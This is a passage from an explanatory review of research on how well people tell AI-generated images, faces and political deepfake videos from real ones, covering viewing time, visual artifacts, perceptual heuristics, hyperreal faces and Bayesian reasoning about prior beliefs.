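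Shi and colleagues also suggest that just knowing a video might be AI-generated leads viewers to search for errors. However, their participants were explicitly told to search, which is a much stronger prompt than general awareness. The detection task also always came second, so practice or tiredness may have affected how people watched. Still, other studies support the broader point that instructions and expectations affect gaze more than whether the material is real or AI-generated. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguishes AI-generated material. In one experiment it covers, telling participants to expect synthetic faces affected their eye movements more consistently than whether the faces were actually synthetic.

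Participants in the Cambridge study judged 66.4% of the clips correctly, and 36 of the 40 people did better than chance. According to the paper's text, they mistook AI-generated clips for real ones (18.1%) more often than real clips for AI-generated ones (15.5%), but a figure caption states the opposite. The two percentages add up to the overall error rate of 33.6%, so they must be shares of all 800 judgements. The difference is about 21 judgements, which could easily be chance. Under either version, participants did not strongly favour either answer.

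### How much the extra seconds add

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on viewing time. The 76% and 74% accuracy rates quoted earlier come from its experiment. Between February and August 2024, 50,444 visitors to a public website gave 749,828 answers about whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and learned the right answer after each one.

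The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 images generated with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After a participant's first five images, the website randomly limited the display time of each later image to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. Random assignment matters because people who choose to look longer may also be more skilled or motivated. The display-time results come from this phase, in which 37,568 participants gave 539,749 answers.

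| Display time | AI-generated images right | Real images right | d′ | AI-generated images "below chance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 1.17 | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 1.48 | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about 77% | 1.58 | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about 77% | 1.65 | 17% |
| No limit | about 82% | about 77% | 1.65 | 17% |

The d′ values are calculated from the group percentages, assuming that accuracy on real images stayed at 77% after five seconds, since Kamali and colleagues report that it levelled off there.

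With one second to look at an image, viewers reached about 70% of the sensitivity that viewers reached with unlimited time. The next four seconds improved sensitivity more than all the time after that. Matthew Groh, who led the research, told Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) that a few more seconds make people much better at the task. The gain in the experiment was moderate, with four extra seconds preventing about 5 errors per 100 images.

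Accuracy probably kept rising only for AI-generated images because people who search an image can find proof that it is fake, such as a merged hand, but rarely proof that it is real. Before Kamali and colleagues removed the easiest items, people correctly identified the most obvious fake 99% of the time, but no real photograph more than 92% of the time.

The last column probably counts images on which participants were not reliably better than chance, although Kamali and colleagues describe these as images identified at rates below chance. If 43% of the images really had been below 50%, the others would have needed to average at least 89% to produce an overall accuracy of 72%. That is hard to believe, because the researchers had excluded every image with an accuracy above 90%. Elsewhere, they describe the 17% as images that people misjudged at rates "consistent with random guessing". On either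 reading, the share fell by more than half as viewers got more time, and about one image in six stayed difficult however long people looked.

The participants had found the website themselves, and Kamali and colleagues collected no information on their age or background. People who seek out such a test are probably more interested in AI fakes than most. They also knew the time limit in advance and clicked a button when they were ready, so they gave the picture their full attention from the start. People scrolling through a feed don't prepare like this, so the 72% at one second is probably too high for ordinary browsing. The generators also date from 2023 and 2024.

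### Flaws that take time to find

Kamali and colleagues sort artifacts into five categories:

- Anatomical: extra fingers, an overlong neck or merged bodies.
- Stylistic: waxy skin, or a glossy look like a film still.
- Functional: objects that could not work or that people use in odd ways, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that melts into a jacket.
- Physical: shadows or reflections that don't fit the scene.
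- Sociocultural: scenes that are very unlikely in real life, such as swimwear at a funeral.

The researchers looked for these artifacts in the 218 AI-generated images that fewer than 80% of participants had recognised. At one second, accuracy was 55% on images with functional flaws, 59% on those with anatomical flaws and 60% on those with stylistic flaws. Accuracy on functional flaws improved most with time, by 18% between one second and unlimited viewing, against 11% for the other two groups. Functional flaws are often away from the main subject, and viewers need to know how the object should look to spot them. Only 54% of answers were correct for an AI-generated image of a person with an asymmetrical, loosely strung tennis racket. For a picture of three students with malformed fingers, 84% were correct.

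Other images looked real at first but fake on inspection. For one of them, accuracy rose from 27% at one second to 70% at 20 seconds. Extra time cannot help if there is nowhere in the picture to look for flaws, and portraits, which show a single face against a blurred background, have the fewest places to look. Portraits made up a disproportionate share of the hardest images, although average accuracy differed little between types (73% for portraits, 77% for full-length figures and 73% for candid groups).

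Participants left 34,675 optional comments explaining why they thought a picture was AI-generated, which a language model sorted by theme. About 61% mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional flaws, yet the researchers had found functional flaws in 58.7% of the images they examined and anatomical ones in 51.4%. Viewers may be checking hands and faces and neglecting other flaws, but the true gap between the flaws present and the flaws people mention could be a good deal smaller. The researchers examined only the harder images, which excludes the most grotesque hands, while the comments apparently covered easy images as well.

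### The effect of picking the best images

Kamali and colleagues chose the 450 AI-generated images in the main phase from more than 3,000, keeping those that did not look obviously fake at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the images, ran each prompt again at least 11 times and added all 482 results to the website. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. Viewers' accuracy was 37% on one hand-picked Stable Diffusion image, but ranged from 42% to 83% on twelve new images from the same prompt.

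The advantage was largest for the most convincing images. Where accuracy on the original was between 30% and 50%, accuracy on the new images was 31 percentage points higher on average. Where it was above 80%, the difference was only 4 points. Part of this pattern is a statistical effect, because an exceptionally convincing image is partly the result of luck, and a new attempt would probably be less convincing.

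When people post only their best AI-generated images, viewers mostly see images whose flaws take longer to find. Judging quickly therefore reduces their accuracy more than it would with a random sample of a generator's output.

### Whether extra seconds still help with newer generators

A glance is enough to spot a generated picture when its overall look is wrong. If only small functional flaws remain, extra seconds help. Once those flaws are gone too, more time makes no difference, as Zhao and colleagues found with StyleGAN faces. Newer generators seem to be leaving fewer of these clues, though some are improving faster than others.

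Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested portraits they had made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Their 1,664 participants had no time limit but took about three seconds per portrait and were right 85.2% of the time. Phone users who said they had relied on texture did 4.0 percentage points better than the rest, and those who cited a painting-like appearance did 2.4 points better. Viewers can notice both qualities quickly in the picture as a whole, which may explain how such fast answers could be so accurate. The participants were volunteers who came through social media and had practised on four portraits with feedback, so they may have been better than average at the task.

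In the same experiment, phone users recognised 88.3% of the Imagen 3 portraits, taking 2.7 seconds on average, but only 79.9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits, taking 3.2 seconds. They spent longer on the harder portraits and still made more mistakes, so how long people choose to look doesn't reliably show whether extra time improves accuracy.

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, by contrast, slower answers were more accurate, and quick ones were barely better than guesses. Participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average to judge hand-picked pictures from Midjourney v7. The study's author concludes that careful inspection improves performance, but participants chose how long to look, and those who took longer may have known more about AI images. Neither experiment randomised viewing time, so Kamali and colleagues' 2024 results remain the best estimate of how much a few seconds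 of viewing improve accuracy, though they may overstate the benefit for images from the strongest current generators.

For video, the comparison has to be between studies. Viewers in the Cambridge experiment saw each clip once, for five seconds, and judged 62.0% of the professional stock-style clips correctly. Accuracy was 62.5% in Xue and colleagues' experiment, where the clips looped. The clips and the viewers differed, but unlimited repetition does not seem to have helped much.

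*Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites a study of face swaps in which cutting the videos to three seconds did not change how well people recognised the manipulation. *MOZAIC* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that detect deepfakes, also compared clip lengths. The systems at first seemed 5 to 8 percentage points better at identifying the type of manipulation in six-second clips than in three-second ones. But the longer clips included none from one generator, which the systems almost never identified. When the researchers removed that generator from the shorter clips as well, the average gain fell to 0.1 points.

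## The visual shortcuts people use

Viewers see the finished picture but not the camera or software that made it, so they can rarely tell directly whether a camera recorded it. They often answer an easier question instead, whether it looks like a photograph, and usually don't notice the switch.

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). On their account, it happens when what a person wants to know is hard to work out, something related comes to mind at once, and slower thinking doesn't correct the substitution. *Beauty Is Human* gives the example that people in a good mood rate their lives as more satisfying overall, presumably because their current mood is easier to judge than their lives as a whole.

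The substitute gave the right answer as long as nearly everything that looked like a photograph was one.

### The lens model

Whether a shortcut works depends on the pictures as well as the viewer. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model measures the two separately for each cue. Cue validity is how strongly the cue is associated with whether a picture is real, for example how much more often AI-generated faces have smooth skin than real ones do. Cue utilisation is how strongly the cue is associated with viewers' judgements, for example how much more often they call a face AI-generated when its skin is smooth than when it isn't.

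Multiplying the two shows how far a cue pushes viewers towards the right answer:

contribution of a cue = validity × utilisation

If AI faces have smoother skin and viewers treat smooth skin as a sign of AI, the cue's validity and the weight viewers give it are both positive, and the cue helps. If viewers instead treat smooth skin as a sign of a real person, the product of the two is negative, and they do worse than if they had ignored the cue. A cue with no validity has a product of zero, but relying on it still does harm because viewers mistake real faces for AI, mistake AI faces for real, and give less weight to better evidence.

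People can keep relying on a visual shortcut after it stops working. A shortcut they learned from one generator's pictures, or from a lifetime of ordinary photographs, may be useless or even misleading when they judge pictures from the next generator.

### Looking like a photograph

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described the realism heuristic in 2008, as part of a theory of how features of a medium prompt people to use shortcuts when judging credibility. He argued that people trust what they can see and hear more than what they only read, because it resembles the world more closely. Caci and colleagues connect this with fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Material that is easy to take in feels familiar, which makes people more inclined to believe it.

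Sundar compared different media, but his idea also predicts that viewers will accept AI-generated images more readily the more they look like photographs. *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2025) tested this with 292 adults in the UK. The pictures had circulated online as disinformation or resembled ones that had. Each participant judged five AI-generated and five authentic pictures, each shown for ten seconds. Some participants saw only realistic-looking pictures, and others saw only unrealistic-looking ones.

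Participants flagged 67% of the unrealistic AI-generated pictures but only 54% of the realistic ones. They were also a little less confident about the realistic ones (5.06 versus 5.40 on a seven-point scale). Emotional content made no reliable difference, although the researchers had expected emotional pictures to pass as real more easily.

The result fits the realism heuristic, but it is a weak test. To sort the pictures, the researchers had asked 75 other people whether each one looked like an actual photograph taken by a camera and whether it showed something that could really happen. The first question is almost the same as the origin question, so the experiment partly shows that pictures that looked like photographs to one group also did to another. The second brings in the plausibility of the event, which depends on prior belief. Farooq and de Vreese also analysed origin verdicts only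 for the AI-generated pictures, so it is unclear whether a realistic look made viewers less sensitive or just moved their criterion towards "real" for every picture.

Participants then saw the verdict of an automatic AI detector and could change their answer. They changed 41% of their answers for realistic pictures and 34% for unrealistic ones, and did so more often when they were less sure. Sundar calls this the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is objective and therefore right. The detector in this experiment was always right, so we can't tell whether participants would have followed a wrong verdict just as readily.

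### Novelty as a sign of AI

If people take a picture's resemblance to a photograph as a sign that it is real, they should be more suspicious of pictures that look unlike the photographs they know. De Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, showed 255 engineering students in Delft pairs of pictures of cars or buildings, each made up of a real photograph and an image generated by Midjourney. Students had up to five seconds to pick out the AI-generated image and were told to be quick. The researchers varied whether each picture showed an ordinary or a futuristic design.

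| Real picture | AI-generated picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Futuristic | 91.3% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 75.8% |
| Futuristic | Futuristic | 70.6% |
| Futuristic | Ordinary | 55.4% |

When the two designs were equally futuristic, students were right about 73% of the time on average. Accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher when only the AI-generated picture showed a futuristic design, and about 18 points lower, close to chance, when only the real one did. The students evidently gave the design about as much weight as all the other cues they noticed, since accuracy was close to chance when the design conflicted with those cues.

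Participants took 1.9 seconds on average to answer when judging by novelty would lead to the right picture and 2.4 seconds when it would lead to the wrong one. The extra half second suggests that some noticed the conflict between novelty and other cues, although they still answered before their time ran out.

Midjourney's futuristic pictures may have been worse fakes, but that can't be the whole explanation. De Winter and colleagues say that these pictures tended to have higher contrast and more detailed textures, which could have made them stand out. Worse fakes alone would have made pairs with two futuristic pictures easier to judge than pairs with two ordinary ones, but they were slightly harder. The real futuristic buildings and cars must have looked artificial too.

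De Winter and colleagues explain the pattern with the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. An ordinary car resembles a typical photograph, and a gleaming concept car resembles a typical AI picture. This is a case of attribute substitution, because people judge how typical an image looks instead of where it came from.

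By design, half of the futuristic pictures in the experiment were real, so novelty was no clue to whether a picture was real. Outside the laboratory it may be some clue, since it is far easier to generate a picture of a futuristic car with Midjourney than to find one to photograph. The students were told after every pair whether they had been right, so they could have learned that novelty was unreliable, but it still had a large effect on their judgments. However, the students were young, mostly male and all engineers, and the pictures came from a single generator and covered only two subjects.

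The shortcut leads people to accept AI-generated pictures of dull subjects and reject real photographs of strange ones. In the Microsoft quiz, almost everyone misjudged a real photograph of a helicopter whose blades appeared frozen.

### Liking and beauty

People also treat their own response to a picture as evidence about who made it. *Beauty Is Human* uses data from an online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether people or AI had made each of 50 artworks. AI had generated 26 of them. Respondents could then name a favourite. They judged their favourites to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, and it appeared for all 50 pictures.

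Liking a picture did not help people tell whether a human had made it. Respondents called 87% of their human-made favourites human-made, compared with 65% among other people judging the same pictures. For AI-made favourites, the figures were 68% and 46%. Both rates were 22 points higher for favourites, which mostly reflects a greater tendency to answer "human-made" and little improvement in telling the two kinds apart. Favourites were also slightly more likely to be AI-made (55.6%) than the other pictures the same people judged (52.2%).

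Disliking AI art did not stop people from picking it as their favourite or mistaking it for human work. Among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did believed a person had made it. Among the most enthusiastic, 60% chose one, but only 56% of those who did believed a person had made it.

These results leave open whether people believe a work is human because they like it, or like it because they believe it is human. Respondents named their favourite after judging all 50 pictures, so some may have chosen from those they already thought were human-made. In a poetry experiment that the paper reanalyses, 230 people rated each poem before judging who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of answering "human". But readers may already have been guessing who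 wrote each poem as they read it. Belief can affect liking, because telling other participants that a named poet rather than an AI program had written the poems raised their ratings by 0.81 points.

Judging artworks also differs from judging photographs. Asking whether a person made a painting invites thoughts about feeling and intention, but a speed camera can take an authentic photograph without either. In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying how people judge photographs. They asked 150 people to rate 109 faces for attractiveness, beauty, trustworthiness and familiarity. They then told participants that some of the faces were AI-generated and asked which ones, although every face was real.

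Most participants called a large portion of the faces fake, often with high confidence. They were more likely to judge a face real if they had rated it as more attractive. According to PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated*, men followed this pattern, while women were more likely to accept both very attractive and very unattractive faces as real.

In lens model terms, this experiment measures utilisation with validity fixed at zero, because all the faces were real and attractiveness could not help to tell real from fake. Participants rated the faces before anyone mentioned AI, so they cannot have marked any down for looking artificial, as art lovers might. Attractive photographs may still differ from others in ways that nobody rated, such as better lighting, so the experiment does not prove that attractiveness itself changed people's judgements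 of whether the faces were real.

### Hyperreal faces

The shortcuts described so far lead people to confuse real and AI-generated pictures, but some facial cues mislead them further. People judge some AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of real people, an effect called hyperrealism. *On the realness of people who do not exist* (Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues, 2022) reported this effect for faces made by generative adversarial networks.

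In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues tried to explain why people judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than real ones. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment with faces from StyleGAN2, a well-known image-generating network. Participants had judged 69.5% of the White AI-generated faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the White real ones. For faces of other races, the two figures were nearly the same (50.5% and 51.3%). About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training photographs were White, which probably made it better at generating White faces.

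Miller and colleagues then repeated the test with 124 White US adults, who each judged 100 White faces with no time limit. The participants judged 65.9% of the AI-generated faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human, giving a d′ of −0.49. The three faces most often judged human were all AI-generated. Participants who misjudged more of the AI-generated faces were also more confident about those faces.

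A negative d′ means that viewers detect a difference between real and AI-generated faces but interpret it the wrong way round. A general leaning towards "real" could not produce this, since it would raise the share judged real for both kinds of face. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* supports this, because its untrained ordinary participants also scored below chance when choosing between a real and an AI-generated face shown side by side.

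To find out what viewers were misreading, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people, who did not know that any of the faces were AI-generated, to each rate faces on one of 14 qualities, such as symmetry or memorability. They put these ratings into a lens model, part of which appears below. A positive figure for validity means that AI-generated faces had more of the quality, and a positive figure for utilisation means that viewers treated it as a sign of a human. The last column multiplies the two, so a positive figure there means that the cue made AI-generated faces seem more human than real ones.

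| Quality of the face | Validity (goes with being AI) | Utilisation (goes with the verdict "human") | Push of AI faces towards "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-proportioned | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Familiar-looking | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Memorable | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Attractive | 0.54 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Symmetrical | 0.68 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Consistent lighting | 0.56 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

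Proportions misled viewers the most. AI-generated faces were much better proportioned than real ones, but viewers took good proportions as a sign of a real person. They interpreted symmetry, attractiveness and lighting correctly, but gave them too little weight to make up for this mistake. They almost ignored how distinctive a face was, although AI-generated faces were clearly less distinctive.

Miller and colleagues explain these differences with face-space theory, in which every face is a point in a space, with the average face at the centre and unusual faces further out. A generator learns the most common features of its training photographs and reproduces them, so its faces cluster near the centre. Such faces look familiar and well proportioned, and they feel normal because people have seen so many like them. This is another case of attribute substitution, in which people judge whether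 the face looks normal instead of whether the person exists.

The finding on attractiveness seems to contradict Makowski and colleagues, whose participants were more likely to accept attractive faces as real. Much of the difference may come from the analysis, because the table shows the effect of attractiveness when the other 13 qualities stay the same. Attractive faces also tend to be well-proportioned and familiar-looking, and both qualities made viewers more likely to answer "human", so attractive faces could still pass as human more often overall.

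A computer program classified the faces with 94% accuracy from the 14 ratings, so the pictures contained plenty of evidence that people can perceive. This matters for the argument about speed because it means that some fakes pass for reasons other than a shortage of evidence. But the program had two advantages over a careful viewer looking at a profile picture, so 94% overstates what that viewer could achieve. It had learned from labelled faces how informative each quality was, and it used ratings averaged across about twenty people per quality.

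### The anterior insula and older viewers

*When fakes feel real*, a newer study from the University of Florida, examined whether hyperrealism increases with age and what happens in the brain. In the experiment, 147 people (61 aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89) rated 40 real and 40 StyleGAN2 faces on a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real). Each face appeared for three seconds, and participants then had three seconds to rate it.

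Both age groups rated the real faces just above the midpoint, at about 0.2. The younger group rated the AI-generated faces 0.43 and the older group 1.28, so the bias was slight in younger adults and more than four times as large in older adults. The selection of faces probably increased both biases, since the researchers picked real faces at random but chose the AI-generated ones by hand from a much larger pool, leaving out those with obvious flaws or poor quality.

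Brain scans of 126 of these participants showed the weaker anterior insula response to AI-generated and real-seeming faces mentioned earlier. Natalie Ebner, who led the study, said in the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) that the weaker response "directly tracks with people thinking the fake faces are more real". The paper goes further and calls it a neural mechanism of the failure to detect deception.

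The scans don't establish that. Someone who has decided that a face is real has less to be unsure about, so lower insula activity could be a result of the judgment rather than its cause. The timing can't show which came first, because the analysis treated the whole six seconds as one event, including the time participants spent choosing a rating. The two findings also aren't independent. Participants rated the AI-generated faces as more real, so any brain region that is less active for faces judged real would tend to be less active for the AI-generated ones.

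Older adults had a much larger bias than younger adults, but the difference in their insula response was no larger. The researchers suggest that the insula has become less sensitive with age, but it is just as possible that it contributes little to the bias and something else causes it. They point to other regions, involved in seeing faces, where younger adults' responses to the two kinds of face differed more than older adults' did. To show that the insula matters, researchers would have to change its activity and see whether people's judgments change too.

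### When polish is a valid cue

Many people say that AI pictures look too perfect, and so treat polish as a sign of AI. "Perfect" covers several features that viewers treat differently, including smooth skin, symmetry, good proportions and beauty, and these differ in how reliably they indicate AI. The belief therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with hyperrealism, in which well-made AI faces pass as human.

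Smooth skin was among the strongest influences on verdicts in the experiment by Miller and colleagues, with a utilisation of −0.56, although skin smoothness hardly differed between StyleGAN2 faces and real ones and so was almost no help in telling them apart. It does seem to have been useful with a different generator. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 real faces and faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. Participants classified 65.5% of the faces correctly. Of the eight qualities the researchers asked about, only reliance on smooth skin was associated with higher accuracy.

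This evidence is indirect, because participants reported afterwards how much they had used each quality and nobody measured how smooth the faces were. But it fits the results of Kim and Kim, whose viewers did better with recent portraits if they said they had relied on texture.

How well a visual cue identifies AI images depends as much on the real photographs they appear among as on the generator. Waxy skin is a good sign of AI among unedited snapshots but a poor one among studio portraits or selfies that a phone has already smoothed. Viewers who rely on it will mistake many beauty-filtered photos of real people for AI images.

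Symmetry and proportion were highly reliable cues for identifying StyleGAN2 faces, and Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught people to use them along with other overall impressions. Some participants reached 100% accuracy, according to PetaPixel's *You’re Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026). In that article, Amy Dawel, who led the work, said that untrained people often take symmetry, proportion and attractiveness as signs of a human. The results in *AI Hyperrealism*, which she co-wrote, were more mixed. Viewers there made this mistake only with proportion, and used symmetry and attractiveness correctly but too little. Dawel also told PetaPixel that her team does not yet know whether the training works for faces from other generators.

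### How cues go out of date

It may not carry over fully. Ivory and colleagues found no hyperrealism with the Firefly faces. Participants judged 73.6% of the real faces to be real, but only 42.7% of the AI-generated ones. They also rated Firefly's faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale), whereas StyleGAN2's were less distinctive. A viewer who had learned from StyleGAN2 to suspect forgettable faces would therefore be more likely to suspect the real faces than Firefly's.

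Ivory and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of generator. Their study also used faces from several ethnic groups, whereas the earlier experiment found hyperrealism only for White faces. But the AI faces of other races in that experiment were still as convincing as real ones, so the mix of races can't explain why Firefly's faces were so much less convincing. The labelled examples that participants saw before the test may also have helped them.

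Faces from newer AI models do not always look more convincing at first glance. Polskie Radio reports a study in which people rated faces from a newer model as less realistic than faces from an older one, even though they found the most advanced models' faces the most trustworthy. Attractive fakes do not always fool people either. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, participants found the AI-generated faces more attractive than the real ones but still told them apart better than chance.

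A malformed hand is still good evidence that a picture is AI-generated, but the absence of visible flaws now means very little. Suppose, for illustration, that a viewer sees equal numbers of real and AI-generated pictures, and that 2% of the real ones seem to contain a flaw. If 60% of the AI-generated pictures have a visible flaw, a picture without one has a 71% chance of being real (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.40)). If generators improve until only 5% have a visible flaw, the chance falls to 51% (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.95)). Viewers who still feel reassured when they check the hands and find nothing wrong therefore have less reason to be as generators improve.

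This is probably why some advice from 2023 now misleads people. Neuroscience News' *Uncanny Average* describes people who still look for distorted teeth and messy backgrounds, which the most advanced face generators have largely stopped producing. People who post AI pictures also discard the ones with obvious flaws, so the best-known cues are the first to disappear from what viewers see.

Ordinary experience does little to correct the habit, because people remember the fakes they spotted by the hands but usually never learn about the flawless ones they accepted. Miller and colleagues warned of a similar problem with teaching people particular facial cues, since those people may stay confident after the cues stop working.

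## How prior beliefs decide when the picture does not

When a viewer has checked the hands, the skin and the background and found nothing wrong, whether they believe the picture depends mostly on what they thought before looking. Probability theory has an exact rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence, and it shows when relying on the prior is sensible.

### Weighing a suspicion against a glance

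Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a picture is AI-generated, the odds are 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). If they think the chance is 80%, the odds are 4.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the viewer's suspicion before looking, and the posterior odds are the suspicion afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence as the chance of getting it from a fake divided by the chance of getting it from a real item.

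Suppose that 55% of fakes and 45% of real items look fake to a viewer. The likelihood ratio for looking fake is then 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or 1.22. If a viewer starts out thinking an item has a 20% chance of being fake, and it looks fake, the odds become 0.25 × 1.22 = 0.31, which is a 23% chance. A viewer who starts at 80% ends at 83%. If 90% of fakes and 10% of real items look fake, the ratio is 9, and the two viewers end at 69% and 97%. The table also covers items that look real.

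| Suspicion before looking | Weak evidence (55% / 45%), looks fake | Weak evidence, looks real | Strong evidence (90% / 10%), looks fake | Strong evidence, looks real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 17% | 69% | 3% |
| 80% | 83% | 77% | 97% | 31% |

With weak evidence, the trusting viewer ends up less than 50% sure that the item is fake and the suspicious viewer more than 50% sure, however the item looks. With strong evidence, both change their minds whenever the item's appearance contradicts their prior belief. Looking at a picture changes a viewer's mind only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the prior odds against the new conclusion. Someone who starts out 20% sure that a picture is fake would need to see a cue more than four times as common in fakes as in real pictures to decide that it is probably fake.

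Good fakes give viewers fairly weak evidence about whether a picture is real. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, participants flagged AI-generated pictures as fake only 1.17 times as often as real ones. For the hardest generator in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the ratio was 1.35.

Relying on the prior makes viewers more accurate in such cases. If one item in five is fake, someone who goes by looks alone in the weak case will be right 55% of the time, while someone who answers "real" every time will be right 80% of the time. In signal-detection terms, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

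c = ln(prior odds that the item is real) ÷ d′

In the strong case, d′ is 2.56 and the best criterion is 0.54, a moderate leaning towards "real". In the weak case, d′ is 0.25 and the best criterion is 5.5, which means calling practically everything real. A response bias, in the technical sense, can therefore be good judgement.

Prior beliefs lead to errors when they are inaccurate, as when someone wrongly thinks that most news photographs are AI-generated. They also lead to errors when people count them twice. A viewer who is 80% sure that an image is fake may see "flaws" only because they expect them. If they treat those flaws as new evidence as strong as their original belief, their odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94% certainty, although they have learned nothing. People may also weigh evidence by what they want to be true. Researchers find these three errors hard to distinguish from one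 another and from sound reasoning based on weak evidence, because all of them produce confident verdicts that fit the viewer's expectations.

### "Would this person say that?"

Viewers who cannot tell whether a video is real by looking at it may rely on what they know about the person in it. If a politician says something out of character, viewers may conclude that the recording is fake. Researchers call this shortcut, treating a mismatch with expectations as a sign that something is wrong, the expectancy violation heuristic.

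An out-of-character remark is evidence of a fake only to the extent that such remarks are more common in fakes than in genuine recordings, which depends on what forgers choose to make. In autumn 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger asked 5,724 Americans to pick out deepfakes from a feed of eight news clips. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, 89% recognised a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election, but only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan.

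Bayes' rule would predict both results. A president's resignation would have been widely reported, so a clip of one that nobody had heard of was almost certainly fake. But genuine debate footage often includes remarks about tax plans. The clips also differed in quality and style, so plausibility may not explain the whole gap.

In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) kept the footage the same and changed the message. They had a specialist make three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the US House of Representatives. In the plausible one, she said the two parties should come closer together, as she had in real life. In the other two, she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans. In July 2022, 601 Americans each watched one of these or a genuine video and wrote down their thoughts, without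 any hint that the video might be fake.

Of those who saw the plausible deepfake, 69.6% accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5% for the implausible ones. Only 11% doubted or rejected its authenticity, compared with 39% for the implausible videos, where the odds of doubt were about five times higher. The remaining answers were about other things, such as the viewer's opinion of Pelosi.

Doubters of the implausible videos often said that the views did not match those of the woman shown (47.1%) or that the footage looked artificial (41.8%). Only 15.6% of those who doubted the plausible video mentioned artificial footage, although all three deepfakes came from the same recording. The surprising message may have led viewers to look harder and notice existing flaws. They may also have rejected the message and then given the footage as their reason.

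Some viewers of the plausible video accepted that Pelosi had made the speech but doubted that she meant it, and one wrote that she seemed to be speaking "under duress". This inference makes sense because a surprising statement raises the probability of every explanation for it. A viewer who thinks politicians are insincere and deepfakes are rare will conclude that the speaker was insincere.

The experiment shows that people use plausibility, but not that this makes them more accurate, because all the implausible videos were fake. Matthew Groh and colleagues tested accuracy in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, using 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them genuine. For the other half, the researchers wrote scripts, had voice actors read them, and used software to match the politicians' lips in real footage to the words.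 The 501 participants judged speeches in randomly assigned formats, some as plain transcripts and others with sound, picture or both. They knew that half the speeches were fabricated, and they learned the right answer after each one.

Participants were right 57% of the time with the transcript alone, 64% with silent video without subtitles, and 81% with sound alone. With sound and picture together, their accuracy is reported as 82% in the paper's discussion and 85% to 86% in its results. Another 41,313 people who found the test online did about as well with full video (82% to 83%), but got 43% of the transcripts right, which is worse than guessing.

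If errors were evenly split between real and fake speeches, the 57% accuracy from the words would give a likelihood ratio of 1.33, and the 82% accuracy from the full video would give 4.6. If a viewer first thought there was a 20% chance that a speech was fake, then judging it fake would raise that chance to 25% based on the words or 53% based on the full video. Asking whether the person would say that is therefore only slightly better than having no evidence, at least for these speeches.

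The design probably explains much of this. Groh and colleagues balanced the set so that both the real and the fabricated speeches included some that matched the politician's known views and some that clashed with them. Being out of character was therefore no clue to whether a speech was fake. The words would have been a much better clue in a set of sensational fakes, such as the resignation clip. A forger who wants to be believed has good reason to write something that sounds like the speaker, and accuracy against such a forger may be lower than 57%.

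Two clips from a later experiment in the same paper show how this shortcut can mislead people about both real and fake videos. Participants did worst among the genuine videos on one in which an open microphone caught Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev of Russia, doubting a remark that seemed too damaging to be real. They did worst among the deepfakes on one of Trump speaking of his phenomenal respect for women in a computer-generated voice, accepting a remark that sounded like something he would say.

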